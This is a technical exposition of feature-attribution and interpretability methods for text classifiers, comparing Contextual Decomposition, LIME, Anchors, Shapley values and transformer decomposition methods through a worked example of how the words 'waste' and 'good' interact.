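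Some of the effect of "good" still gets into β. If the inputs of 1 and −1.5 from the tanh example came from "waste of" and "good", then "good" would lower the phrase's share of the new content from 0.76 to 0.60. The undivided output gate adds a little more of this effect, since the network computes it from all the words so far. Jin and colleagues object that the score of a phrase therefore depends on its context.

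Jumelet and colleagues think that CD loses relevant information when it moves all mixed products to γ. Their example is a language model that has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The subject determines which form is right, but the words in between determine when the verb is due. They argue that if other words open a gate and let the subject's information through, the information still comes from the subject. Their Generalised Contextual Decomposition therefore credits a phrase with its own content even when other words control the gate. In the forget-gate example, this moves −0.2 from γ to β, and the phrase part becomes 0.7, which is what the network keeps. The opposite product, in which the phrase opens a gate for other words' content, stays in γ, so even this version leaves the content of "good" out of the score of "waste of".

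Jumelet and colleagues used their version to study a two-layer LSTM language model pretrained on Wikipedia. Its predictions of plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but its predictions of singular verbs did not. The singular seemed to be a default stored in the model's biases. Researchers can choose which products count toward a phrase's contribution, so they can use the method to study different questions about the same network, but the contribution has no single meaning until they make that choice.

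### Somebody has to choose the phrase

CD can score any phrase, but the user has to choose which phrases to score. A user studying "good" can get scores for "good", "waste of good" or "good performance", and can subtract some of these scores from others to measure how the words interact. But a user who scores only "waste of" learns nothing about the other phrases.

One can also score every span and look for the highest. A review of n words has n(n + 1)/2 spans, so the five-word review has 15 and a 20-word review has 210. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) report in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* that scoring one phrase takes about as much computation as running the network once. Scoring every span of a 20-word review therefore takes far less computation than LIME's default of 5,000 runs. But the average Yelp review has 160 words, which makes nearly 13,000 spans. Murdoch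 and colleagues used only Yelp reviews of at most 40 words to save computation.

Even when all the scores can be computed, 210 are too many for most people to read, let alone 13,000. Singh and colleagues noted that no earlier work had shown how to search the possible groups for a few worth displaying. They proposed ACD, a clustering method that builds longer phrases out of shorter ones.

### What CD needs and what it saves

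Unlike LIME, CD needs the network's weights, biases and all intermediate states, so it cannot explain a classifier available only through a web service. Someone must also derive splitting rules for every kind of operation in the network. Chen and colleagues criticize this requirement because it demands a deep understanding of the architecture. In their experiments, they ran LIME on an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, but CD only on the LSTM.

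In exchange, CD doesn't use perturbed texts, so it never runs the classifier on inputs like "a of good performance". It also doesn't require choosing a sample size or bandwidth, and running it twice on the same phrase gives the same score.

CD also depends on choices, such as adding the bias first, leaving the output gate whole and assigning the mixed products to γ, and other researchers have chosen differently. Murdoch and colleagues made the first choice because it improved results, and the second because decomposing the gate did not. Their experiments mostly test whether the scores agree with the weights of a bag-of-words model and with human labels. If they picked the rules by the same standard, the rules may favour scores that people expect to see.

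The fact that β and γ add up exactly to the total doesn't show that the division between them is correct, because a method that put everything into γ and nothing into β would also add up. In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) write that the total is exact but the division between the two parts is an approximation.

### Convolutional networks

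Godin et al. and Singh et al. developed rules for convolutional networks (CNNs) at about the same time. A CNN slides a set of filters along the text, and each filter computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring positions. The ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero, and max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest value in the whole text.

The weighted sum splits easily because every position is either inside the phrase or outside it. For ReLU, Godin and colleagues use the averaging rule and put the bias into γ. For max-pooling, they find the position with the highest value in the real network and keep its phrase part and rest part. A phrase that lies entirely outside that position's window therefore gets nothing from that filter, even if its own window had a value almost as high.

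Their networks read single words letter by letter and predicted grammatical features in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish, so the "phrases" were groups of letters. For the Spanish adjective "económicas", CD gave the highest score for feminine gender to the "a" and the highest score for plural to the "s", as a linguist would. They also added an artificial letter that revealed the answer, and CD correctly identified it.

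Singh and colleagues started from much the same rules, but these did not work well on deeper networks for recognising images. They made two changes. The first is to divide each bias in proportion to the size of the two parts:

β_new = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

If Wβ is 2, Wγ is −1 and the bias is 0.6, the phrase gets two thirds of the bias, for a total of 2.4, and the rest totals −0.8. The second change is to apply ReLU to the phrase part alone and set γ to the ReLU of the whole sum minus that result.

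The change to the ReLU rule can double a phrase's score. Suppose the phrase contributes an input of 1 and the rest contributes −1.5, so the true output is ReLU(−0.5) = 0. The averaging rule gives the phrase 0.5 and the rest −0.5, while the rule of Singh and colleagues gives them 1 and −1. Both pairs add up to zero, and we cannot determine from the network alone which is right. An advantage of the newer rule is that the rest no longer affects the phrase's share at this step, although it still affects that share through the division of the biases.

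With these changes, CD became usable on networks with many layers. Singh and colleagues found that a network had labelled one ImageNet photograph "puck" based on the hockey player's skates as well as the puck. This is the same kind of fault as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" and "Host". A later overview, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021), also applies CD to transformed inputs, such as the frequencies that make up an image, which may mean more to a scientist than single pixels do.

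### From LSTMs to transformers

CD was harder to apply to transformers, because self-attention multiplies vectors from different positions and then applies a softmax to the results. In 2019 Jin and colleagues ran CD on BERT, along with their own variant, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD). SCD draws new neighbouring words from a language model, usually 20 sets of ten words, and averages the phrase part over these contexts. It does not decompose the softmax. On BERT, the original CD scores correlated with human ratings of SST phrases at 0.31, compared with 0.60 for SCD.

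Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, give rules for the attention operation itself and call the result CD-T. Attention computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. The product of one position's query with another position's key is the attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into the mixing weights for the values. CD-T splits this operation as follows:

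1. It splits queries, keys and values with the rule for linear layers, dividing the biases in proportion.
2. The phrase part of an attention score is the product of the phrase parts of the query and the key. Everything else in the score goes to γ.
3. The phrase part of the attention weights is the softmax of the phrase parts of the scores.
4. The phrase part of the output is the phrase part of the weights times the phrase part of the values. Again, γ gets the remainder.

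These rules have an odd effect on a phrase like "waste of". In a transformer that reads just the five words of the review, "good" is outside the phrase, so in the first layer the phrase part of its query is zero, and so are the phrase parts of all its attention scores. The softmax of five zeros gives every position a weight of 0.2, so CD-T counts 0.2 of the value of "waste" as the phrase's contribution at "good", whatever weight the network actually used. If the true weight was 0.6, the other 0.4 goes to γ. Attention from "good" to "waste" is an obvious way for a transformer to combine the two words, and most of it would be missing from the phrase score at that step, much as with the gates of the LSTM.

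### Using CD-T to find circuits

Hsu and colleagues used CD mainly to find circuits, small sets of network components that together produce a particular behaviour, rather than to study words. Their components were attention heads, the separate attention operations that run side by side in each layer. CD can start anywhere in the network, because β and γ can be any two vectors that add up to an internal state.

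CD-T sets γ to each head's average output over a collection of texts and β to the head's deviation from that average on the text in question. It then carries both parts forward to a target, which at first is the network's output. The relevance of a head is the size of β at the target divided by the size of γ there. The algorithm keeps the most relevant heads, removes any that prove unnecessary, makes the remaining ones the new targets, and looks for earlier heads that feed into them. It stops when the circuit performs about as well as the whole network, or when another round brings no improvement.

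CD-T was tested on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. In one, a sentence mentions two people and then one of them again, and the model has to continue with the other name. CD-T's rankings separated the heads in the manual circuits from the others with an average ROC-AUC of 0.97. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC, an established method that replaces activations one after another, often took hours. EAP, a faster approximation, took about as long as CD-T but was slightly less accurate on two of the tasks.

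On the task with the two names, a circuit with 0.4% of the components was enough, counting each head at each position as a separate component. Completing a description of a Python function took 31.3% of the heads, so that circuit was not small. The manual circuits also performed better than CD-T's at the same size. Hsu and colleagues describe their circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, but their test measures the share of random circuits that a given circuit beats. The figure therefore means that CD-T's circuits did better than at least 80% of the random ones, even when the random circuits contained up to about 60% of the network.

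The relevance measure also ignores sign. It can find a head that works against the correct answer, which is useful for mapping a circuit, but it does not distinguish that head from one that supports the answer. Explaining a sentiment label requires the sign, so one would have to use the class scores instead, as Murdoch and colleagues did.

### Decomposition methods in 2025

By 2025, several other methods divided a transformer's output among its inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them, though not CD. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the layers, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution. AttnLRP is a version of LRP that also passes shares back to the queries and keys. ALTI-Logit works forwards and adds up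 what each layer contributes to the score.

LRP, ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP all simplify the network by treating the scaling factor in the normalisation layers as fixed. Unlike AttnLRP, LRP and ALTI-Logit also treat the attention weights as constants, as if the words had no influence on them.

For the comparison, Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. A good explanation, they assumed, should highlight the subject. They counted how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words):

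| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

No method was best on all three models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why, given how similar the architectures are. On BERT, the most relevant of the three for sentiment classifiers, AttnLRP did no better than simply measuring how sensitive the output was to each token. The test also assumes that the subject should get a high weight, which is a problem if transformers treat the singular as a default, as Jumelet and colleagues' LSTM did. A faithful explanation of a singular verb might then give the subject little weight.

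Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, returned to a forward calculation like CD's. CD carries two parts through the network, while DePass can carry one for each word in a single pass. It keeps the attention weights at the values the network computed, so each part moves through an attention layer separately. In the feedforward layers, which process each position by itself, each neuron's output depends on all the parts together. DePass divides that output among the parts with a softmax over how strongly each one activates the neuron. Since a softmax never gives zero, even a part that reduces the neuron's activation is assigned some of its output.

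Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer more than masking the top tokens from gradient-based or attention-based methods. When they kept only the highest-ranked tokens, the methods were about equal. The comparison did not include CD-T or AttnLRP, so it does not show which decomposition is best.

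They also gave models false information along with a question, and used DePass to find and mask the misleading tokens. On one set of factual questions, the false information lowered a smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy from 58% to 10%. Masking with DePass raised it to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier masking method. Across six models and two sets of questions, DePass did better than the earlier method in ten of twelve comparisons.

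Unlike CD, however, DePass does not separate out the joint effect of words in a review like "a waste of good performance". It has one part per word, and its scores sum to the model's output, so it is an additive explanation. "Waste" and "good" would each get an exact share, with any joint effect already divided between the words. DePass also holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out how "waste" may have changed the attention that "good" received.

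## Why word scores cannot show how "waste" and "good" combine

LIME's surrogate is also additive, so any joint effect of "waste" and "good" has to go into the single-word scores. The invented four-case model is small enough that we can do LIME's fit by hand and see what happens to the model's interaction of 1.8.

### Fitting the four cases with two word scores

The simplest fit gives all four cases equal weight, so the best score for a word is its average effect with and without the other word. "Good" lowers the model's score by 1.5 when "waste" is absent and raises it by 0.3 when "waste" is present, which averages to −0.6. "Waste" adds 2.0 on its own and 3.8 beside "good", which averages to 2.9. The intercept, the surrogate's output when neither word is present, is −0.45.

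| Words present | Model | Additive fit | Model minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| "waste" alone | 2.0 | 2.45 | −0.45 |
| "good" alone | −1.5 | −1.05 | −0.45 |
| both | 2.3 | 1.85 | +0.45 |

Every error is 0.45 in size, a quarter of the interaction. An additive model cannot reproduce any of the interaction, and least squares spreads it evenly over the four cases.

In the full review, "good" pushed the prediction towards NEGATIVE, although its score of −0.6 suggests that it pushed towards POSITIVE. The score is correct as an average, but half of that average comes from texts without "waste", and the user asked about a review that contains it.

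The surrogate's R² is about 0.92 here, which most people would call a good fit, even though the surrogate misses the interaction entirely. R² is high because "waste" has such a large effect that its score alone accounts for 88% of the variation. The interaction accounts for 8%, twice as much as the score of "good". A high R² on a real review therefore doesn't rule out an interaction between two particular words.

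### Two models with the same scores

A second model could output exactly the fitted values in the table, −0.45, 2.45, −1.05 and 1.85. This model would be additive, so its interaction would be zero. LIME would still give it the same scores as the first model, 2.9 for "waste" and −0.6 for "good".

Both models label the review NEGATIVE, but they treat "good" differently. If the reviewer had left out "good" and written "a waste of performance", the first model's probability of NEGATIVE would fall from 0.91 to 0.88, while the second model's would rise from 0.86 to 0.92. Somebody who has only the two word scores cannot tell which model the scores describe.

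Many other models have the same word scores, because adding any multiple of the error pattern (plus, minus, minus, plus) to the outputs changes the interaction but not the fitted scores. One of these models has an interaction of −1.8, and in it "good" lowers the output by 1.5 when it appears beside "waste". With equal weights, the word scores therefore contain no information about the interaction.

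R² does differ between the first two models, since it is 1 for the second. But R² is a single number for the whole text, so it can't show which words interact. In a longer review, the unexplained 8% of the variance could come from any pair of words, or from softmax making an additive model nonlinear. To identify the pair, the surrogate would need an extra term for it. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) extends additive explanations in roughly this way, by adding groups of variables.

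Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem covers methods whose scores add up exactly to the change in the output. LIME's scores need not, so the theorem doesn't apply to LIME directly. The paper's practical advice is still relevant. Once the user has a definite question, running the model a few times can work better than a complex attribution method, and two runs are enough to find out what "good" did in this review.

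### A narrower neighbourhood

One could object that equal weights are unfair to LIME, which is supposed to be local and gives less weight to texts with more words missing. Suppose that each deletion multiplies a text's weight by e, a number between 0 and 1. The full text then has a weight of 1, the two texts with one word missing have a weight of e, and the text with neither word has e². The score of "good" becomes

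0.3 − 1.8 · e/(1 + e)

where e/(1 + e) is the share of the weight on texts without "waste". The smaller e is, the closer the score gets to 0.3, the effect of "good" in the full review.

| e | Score of "waste" | Score of "good" | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | −0.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 3.64 | +0.14 | 0.98 |
| close to 0 | 3.8 | +0.3 | 1 |

The explanation can therefore give "good" a negative, positive or zero score for the same model. At e = 0.2 it shows "good" as irrelevant, although the word changes the output in both situations. R² rises with each row of the table while the interaction stays at 1.8, because the surrogate has to account for less and less of the model's behavior away from the full text.

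The scores in the last row equal those of leave-one-out, which removes one word and records the change in the output. They are accurate for this review but easy to misread. A user who sees +0.3 may conclude that the classifier treats "good" as a criticism, when on its own the word lowers the output by 1.5. The two scores also add up to 4.1, although deleting both words lowers the output by only 2.3. Each word's score includes the whole interaction, so their sum counts it twice.

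Jin and colleagues show both kinds of misreading with the phrase "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so leave-one-out gives the word a negative score. Shapley values split the phrase's negative score between "not" and "interesting". A reader cannot see from either method's scores that "not" reversed the meaning of a positive word.

LIME's own weights do not follow this simple rule, but for a five-word review one can solve its regression exactly over the 31 perturbed texts. At the default bandwidth, LIME fitted to the logit of the four-case model gives "waste" 3.18 and "good" −0.32, with an R² of 0.94. The other three words get −0.08 each, although the model does not use them. With the bandwidth at 0.1 and enough samples, the score of "good" becomes +0.05. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same kind of reversal for the word "came". They do not say what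 caused it, but an interaction is enough to produce one.

The same problem affects other kinds of data and other additive methods. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) explained a model of survival on the Titanic that gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 0.96 probability of surviving. They used a method that adds one fact at a time and records each change in the average prediction. Adding second class before the boy's age lowered the prediction by about 7 percentage points, but adding it after his age raised the prediction by 48 points. Most second-class passengers were adults, so class affects the prediction differently once age is included. SHAP, which averages over such orders, gave the boy's age a score of +0.41, while LIME gave it −0.16.

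### Rules that need both words

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME does with an interaction in its purest form, a model that outputs 1 if p particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Their formula is long, but it becomes simple when the text is long and the bandwidth so wide that all perturbed texts count equally. Since LIME draws the number of deletions uniformly, the chance that p given words all survive is then about 1/(p + 1). Each word in the rule gets a score of about

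6 · (1/(p + 1) − 1/(p + 2))

and all other words get a score near zero. For a rule with one word this is 6 · (1/2 − 1/3) = 1, as it should be. For a rule with two words it is 6 · (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/2 each.

A model that adds 0.5 for each of the two words present gets the same LIME scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of the individual models, so each word gets a score of 0.5. On a review with only one of the words, the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5.

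The same property explains the numbers for "good". The four-case model adds 2.0 for "waste", −1.5 for "good", and 1.8 if both are present. LIME gives each word its own value unchanged, plus a share of the 1.8. With a share of one half, "good" gets −1.5 + 0.9 = −0.6, as in the fit with equal weights. In the five-word review at the default bandwidth, the share is about 0.65, which gives −0.32. So the score for "good" combines the word's own effect with part of the interaction, and the size of that part depends on LIME's settings and the length of the text. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask researchers to report such choices whenever they publish attribution scores.

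Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also split interactions. With a baseline of zero, both methods give one half to each input when the model multiplies two inputs that equal 1. On the four-case model, Shapley values measured from the text with neither word are again 2.9 and −0.6, though these do add up to the full change of 2.3.

An even split can also make unequal inputs look equal. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, where each input equals 1 and has an average of 0. All three inputs get the same Shapley value, although a change in X₂ or X₃ affects the output twice as much as the same change in X₁. The paper proposes giving X₂ and X₃ one joint score.

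Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, ran LIME on classifiers defined by simple word rules, using real reviews. One classifier outputs POSITIVE if a review contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". On a review with all three words, LIME gave "not" and "bad" equal positive scores and "good" a higher one. From these scores, a user can see that the three words matter and that "good" matters most, but not that "not" has no effect without "bad".

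Another of their classifiers checks for "not" and "bad" together or "very" and "good" together. LIME gives all four words the same score. It would also score them equally if the classifier paired "not" with "very" and "bad" with "good", because LIME's sampling treats all words alike, so the scores don't show which words the classifier pairs.

### "Not bad" and "not good"

In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if a model is highly non-linear even close to the prediction. They thought this acceptable because linear explanations had worked well for several complex models in their experiments. Later that year, the workshop paper *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) added that users cannot easily tell how far the "local region" extends, or where inside it the linear approximation is good.

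In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained a sentiment LSTM that labels "This movie is not bad" POSITIVE. LIME gives "not" a positive score here, which is reasonable because without "not" the sentence would call the film bad. But a reader who applies that score to a sentence with "not good" will expect "not" to push the prediction toward POSITIVE there too, and the LSTM labels that sentence NEGATIVE. LIME computes each sentence's explanation to be accurate near that sentence, and the reader cannot learn from either one when "not" is positive.

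Their alternative is the anchor, a set of words that is enough to determine the label. To test a candidate, the method keeps its words and replaces others at random with words of the same part of speech, with similar words more likely to be chosen. If the label stays the same at least 95% of the time, the candidate is an anchor. The search starts from an empty set and adds one word at a time, giving priority to anchors that apply to many texts. For the two sentences, the method found that "not bad" practically guarantees POSITIVE and "not good" practically guarantees NEGATIVE.

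Anchors work well here because the combination of words decides the label. In the four-case model, the label is NEGATIVE whenever "waste" is present, with or without "good", so the anchor would be "waste" alone. The explanation would leave out "good" and give us less information about it than LIME does. An anchor with two words also doesn't prove that they interact. A model that gives half a point for each word and requires more than 0.75 for a POSITIVE label needs both words, even though it only adds their scores.

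Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's behaviour. The 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, saw explanations and then predicted the model's output on new cases or answered "I don't know". For a model that answers questions about an image, the predictions they made were right 93% of the time after one anchor, 57.5% after one LIME explanation and 61.5% with no explanation. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, the predictions they made were right about 98% of the time after either one anchor or one LIME explanation.

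On a task about incomes, LIME users also made predictions for more of the cases after one explanation than anchor users did (89% against 43%), but they were right less often (68% against 100%). This fits the "not bad" example, in which the reader applies a score where it no longer holds. But the study was small, and none of its tasks was about sentiment.

Anchors can leave out a word that the classifier requires. Lopardo and Garreau tested a classifier that requires both "very" and "good" on a restaurant review that repeats "very". When "very" occurs four times, the anchor contains both words, but when it occurs five times, the anchor omits "very". They used a version that masks each occurrence with a probability of one half. At least one of four occurrences therefore survives 93.75% of the time, just below the 95% threshold, while at least one of five survives 96.9% of the time. The anchor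 omits "very" in the second case because masking rarely removes all five occurrences.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be preferable to an anchor when a prediction is close to the boundary between two labels. In their example, a model gives a man a 57% probability of having a high salary. Almost any change to his data reverses the prediction, so the anchor needs nine conditions and applies to hardly anyone else. LIME's list at least shows which facts counted for and against the prediction.

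### When word scores are enough

For some purposes the interaction doesn't matter. A user checking whether a classifier relies on a word it should ignore only needs that word to appear in the explanation, and it usually will even if it is credited with only half of a joint effect. In the newsgroup example, it made no difference whether "Posting" and "Host" acted separately or together, because neither should have affected the prediction.

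There is good evidence that LIME finds the words a classifier uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on reviews of books and DVDs so that each prediction depended on at most ten known words, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Some of the classifiers were decision trees, in which the effect of one word can depend on another. Lopardo and Garreau also found that LIME identified the most important words of logistic models better and faster than Anchors.

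People without training can use such lists. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the newsgroup classifier on web pages about religion, where its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 94% on newsgroup posts. They asked crowd workers to mark the words in LIME's explanations that should not count, and retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took a worker under 11 minutes in total, the classifier was considerably more accurate on the web pages.

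The same holds for images, where LIME scores patches instead of words. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

LIME is better at showing that a classifier uses a word than at showing that it ignores one, because a word with a score near zero may still affect the prediction, as "good" does at e = 0.2.

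Word scores are also enough if the classifier's output is nearly a sum of separate contributions from each word, as in a bag-of-words model and perhaps often in an LSTM, because there is little interaction to miss. Yet additive methods do not always explain even mostly additive models well. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built 2,000 artificial models as sums of known parts, some of which combined several inputs. For each of those parts, they compared its true contribution with the total of its inputs' scores, so a method was not penalized for dividing an interaction among its inputs. All the methods they tested, including LIME and SHAP, still became less accurate as interactions became more numerous or involved more inputs. However, they used tables and images, for which LIME works differently than it does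 for text, and Mardaoui and Garreau's results for linear text classifiers are more encouraging.

Transformers may be further from additive than LSTMs. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a simple transformer without position vectors cannot give each word a fixed score and add up the scores, except in trivial cases. Attention weights always sum to 1, so attention computes an average. For a text of "good" repeated any number of times, that average stays the same, whereas an additive model's output would grow with every repetition. They also trained BERT, which does have position vectors, on IMDB reviews. When they joined two texts, BERT's log odds for the result were not the sum of its log odds for the two parts.

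This is a serious objection to using word scores to describe a transformer in general, but a weaker objection to using them to explain a single prediction. The proof requires the model to be additive on every possible text up to some length. LIME only has to approximate the model on copies of one review with some words removed, and an additive fit may still be close on those.

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate with two scores per word, one for the word's effect when it appears alone and one for its weight when other words are present. The output is the average of the first scores, weighted by the second. This can represent a case where "waste" overrides "good", which a single score per word cannot. But a weighted average never exceeds the largest score in it, so with 2.0 for "waste" and −1.5 for "good", the surrogate cannot reach the 2.3 that the four-case model gives to both words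 together.

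## What a phrase score shows and what it leaves out

Contextual Decomposition (CD) can score phrases as well as single words, so the argument against LIME's word scores does not automatically apply to it. A user can score "waste of good", "waste of" and "good" separately and compare the results. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of both methods. It is true of the CD explanation they print, but not of every way CD can be used. However, the obvious way to get interactions from CD has a weakness of its own.

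### Subtracting the parts from the phrase

Murdoch and colleagues designed CD partly to extract interactions. They take the score of a phrase and subtract the scores of its parts:

interaction = score("waste of good") − score("waste of") − score("good")

If a phrase's score were the output of the four-case model with only that phrase present, the calculation would be 2.3 − 2.0 − (−1.5) = 1.8, which is the model's true interaction.

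Most attribution methods cannot show how the words in a phrase combine, because they score the phrase by adding up the scores of its words. Subtracting the word scores from the phrase score therefore gives zero for any model. Of the five methods that Murdoch and colleagues compared, only CD and leave-one-out score a phrase directly.

They tried the subtraction on negations. Using SST's phrase labels, they searched its training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that split into a negation and a phrase with its own sentiment. They identified negations using a list of eleven words, including "not", "never", "lacks" and "nothing". The search found positive negations, such as "isn't a bad film", and negative ones, such as "isn't very interesting". For each, they subtracted the CD scores of the negation word and the negated phrase from that of the whole.

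The interaction scores clearly separated positive negations from negative ones. They also fell at the extremes of the distribution for all short phrases, so the LSTM combined "not" with its neighbour differently from most pairs of words. Leave-one-out separated the two groups less well. Many of its scores for both groups were close to zero, so someone relying on it would often conclude that the words did not interact.

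This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned something about negation beyond a fixed score for "not", and that CD can detect it. However, the evidence is a plot, with no measure of how well the groups separate. The plot also groups negations by their human labels, so where the LSTM misread a negation, a faithful score would fall on the wrong side and make CD look worse. That probably did not happen often, since the LSTM labelled most reviews correctly.

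CD also gives a vector for each phrase, the phrase part β of the last state. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over the data and found the nearest neighbours of particular interactions. The neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "never satisfactory". Murdoch and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that the network treats many negations alike rather than memorising each one separately.

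### "Used to be my favorite"

Phrase scores can be informative even without the subtraction, because they can show a reader that two phrases have opposite sentiment. One Yelp review contains the words "used to be my favorite". CD scored "used to be" as strongly negative and "my favorite" as strongly positive. The other four methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative in this review, although it has a more positive coefficient than 93% of words in a bag-of-words model.

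To check whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for similar cases. They scored phrases of up to five words with a logistic regression on short word sequences, and kept the strongly positive or negative phrases that contained a strong subphrase of the opposite sentiment. CD gave positive and negative subphrases clearly separate distributions of scores, while the other methods gave them nearly the same distribution.

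They ran a similar test on longer stretches of text, using SST reviews in which a phrase with the opposite human label from the whole review made up between one and two thirds of the words. One such review praises an actress, then complains about her choices. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far apart the scores of positive and negative phrases were. This statistic is 0 when the two distributions do not differ in the expected direction and 1 when they do not overlap.

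| Method | Separation of positive and negative phrases |
|---|---|
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.74 |
| Gradient | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition (an earlier method for LSTMs) | 0 |

The other methods may still have been right about "favorite". Without that word, the phrase would read "used to be my", which is hardly a complaint. If removing "favorite" makes the classifier's prediction less negative, then the word did push this review towards NEGATIVE, and a method that measures the effect of removing it should score it that way. For the same reason, leave-one-out correctly gives "good" a score of +0.3 towards NEGATIVE in the four-case model.

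The experiments therefore show mainly that CD's scores come closer to the sentiment a phrase has by itself. Such a score is more useful for seeing how praise ended up inside a complaint, because the user can compare it with the score of the longer phrase. Leave-one-out is better for finding out what would happen if the reviewer had left out "favorite".

### The score of "waste of" by itself

None of this helps a reader who sees only the explanation that Chen and colleagues print, with "waste of" highlighted. The phrase's score alone does not show how much of it comes from "waste" and "of" in combination. To find that, the reader would also need the two words' own scores to subtract from it. Even then, the result would be the interaction between "waste" and "of", which is of little interest.

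The phrase "waste of" doesn't include "good", so the products of their interaction are mixed with the other contributions in the rest part γ. The user can also score "waste of good", which brings these products into β, and then subtract. The products of "good" and "performance" are still in γ, and the user would need to score another phrase to see them.

So the user has to know which two neighbouring spans to use in the subtraction. A five-word review has 20 such pairs, and a 20-word review has 1,330. Murdoch and colleagues avoided this problem in the negation experiment by using SST's phrase structure and a list of negation words. "Waste" is not on that list, so their search would have missed "a waste of good performance".

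Singh and colleagues automated the search with their clustering method, ACD. It starts from the CD scores of single words and uses the CD interaction to decide which groups to join. In each round, it selects the groups whose scores are close to the highest, adds them to the tree, and extends each with a neighbouring word to make new candidates. The user sees the tree with a CD score at every node and does not have to pick a phrase in advance.

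Chen and colleagues' complaint therefore applies to a single displayed CD score but not to CD as a scoring method, because ACD had already built trees from CD's interactions two years earlier. That does not show the interactions are accurate.

### The objection that the parts depend on each other

Jin and colleagues argue that CD scores are unsuitable for calculating the surplus from combining two phrases. Following game theory, they define this surplus as the importance of the combination minus the importance of each phrase on its own. For this subtraction to work, the score of one phrase must at least not depend on the other phrase. CD scores do depend on it, because the averaging rule for tanh and σ uses the input from the rest of the review.

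In the earlier tanh example, the phrase contributes an input of 1. Varying the input from the rest shows the effect. CD again gives the phrase the average of the two increases.

| Input from the rest | Increase if the phrase comes first | Increase if the phrase comes last | CD's share for the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| +1.5 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

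The phrase is the same in every row. With +1.5 from the rest, tanh is already near its maximum of 1, so adding the phrase last has little effect and its share falls to 0.42. If "good" supplied the input of −1.5, replacing it with a word that supplied +1.5 would change the score of "waste of" even though that phrase stayed the same.

The subtraction is affected more than these numbers show. In the four-case model, a word is "first" when it appears alone and "last" when it is added to the other word, as in leave-one-out.

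| How the scores are calculated | "waste" | "good" | Both words | Both minus the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (alone) | 2.0 | −1.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Last (leave-one-out) | 3.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Average of the two | 2.9 | −0.6 | 2.3 | 0 |

Subtracting the two words' scores from the phrase's score gives the correct interaction when each word is scored alone. Leave-one-out includes the interaction in both words' scores, so the subtraction gives it with the wrong sign. CD's rule averages these two kinds of word score, so the interaction cancels out. The wrong sign need not have hurt leave-one-out in the negation experiment, where only the separation of the groups mattered.

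CD applies the averaging rule only inside each tanh and σ, not to the whole model, but the cancellation happens there too. If the only inputs to a tanh are 1 from "waste" and −1.5 from "good", the two words' separate shares add up to exactly the share CD gives them together. Subtracting the separate shares from the joint share therefore gives zero, although the true interaction is −0.32.

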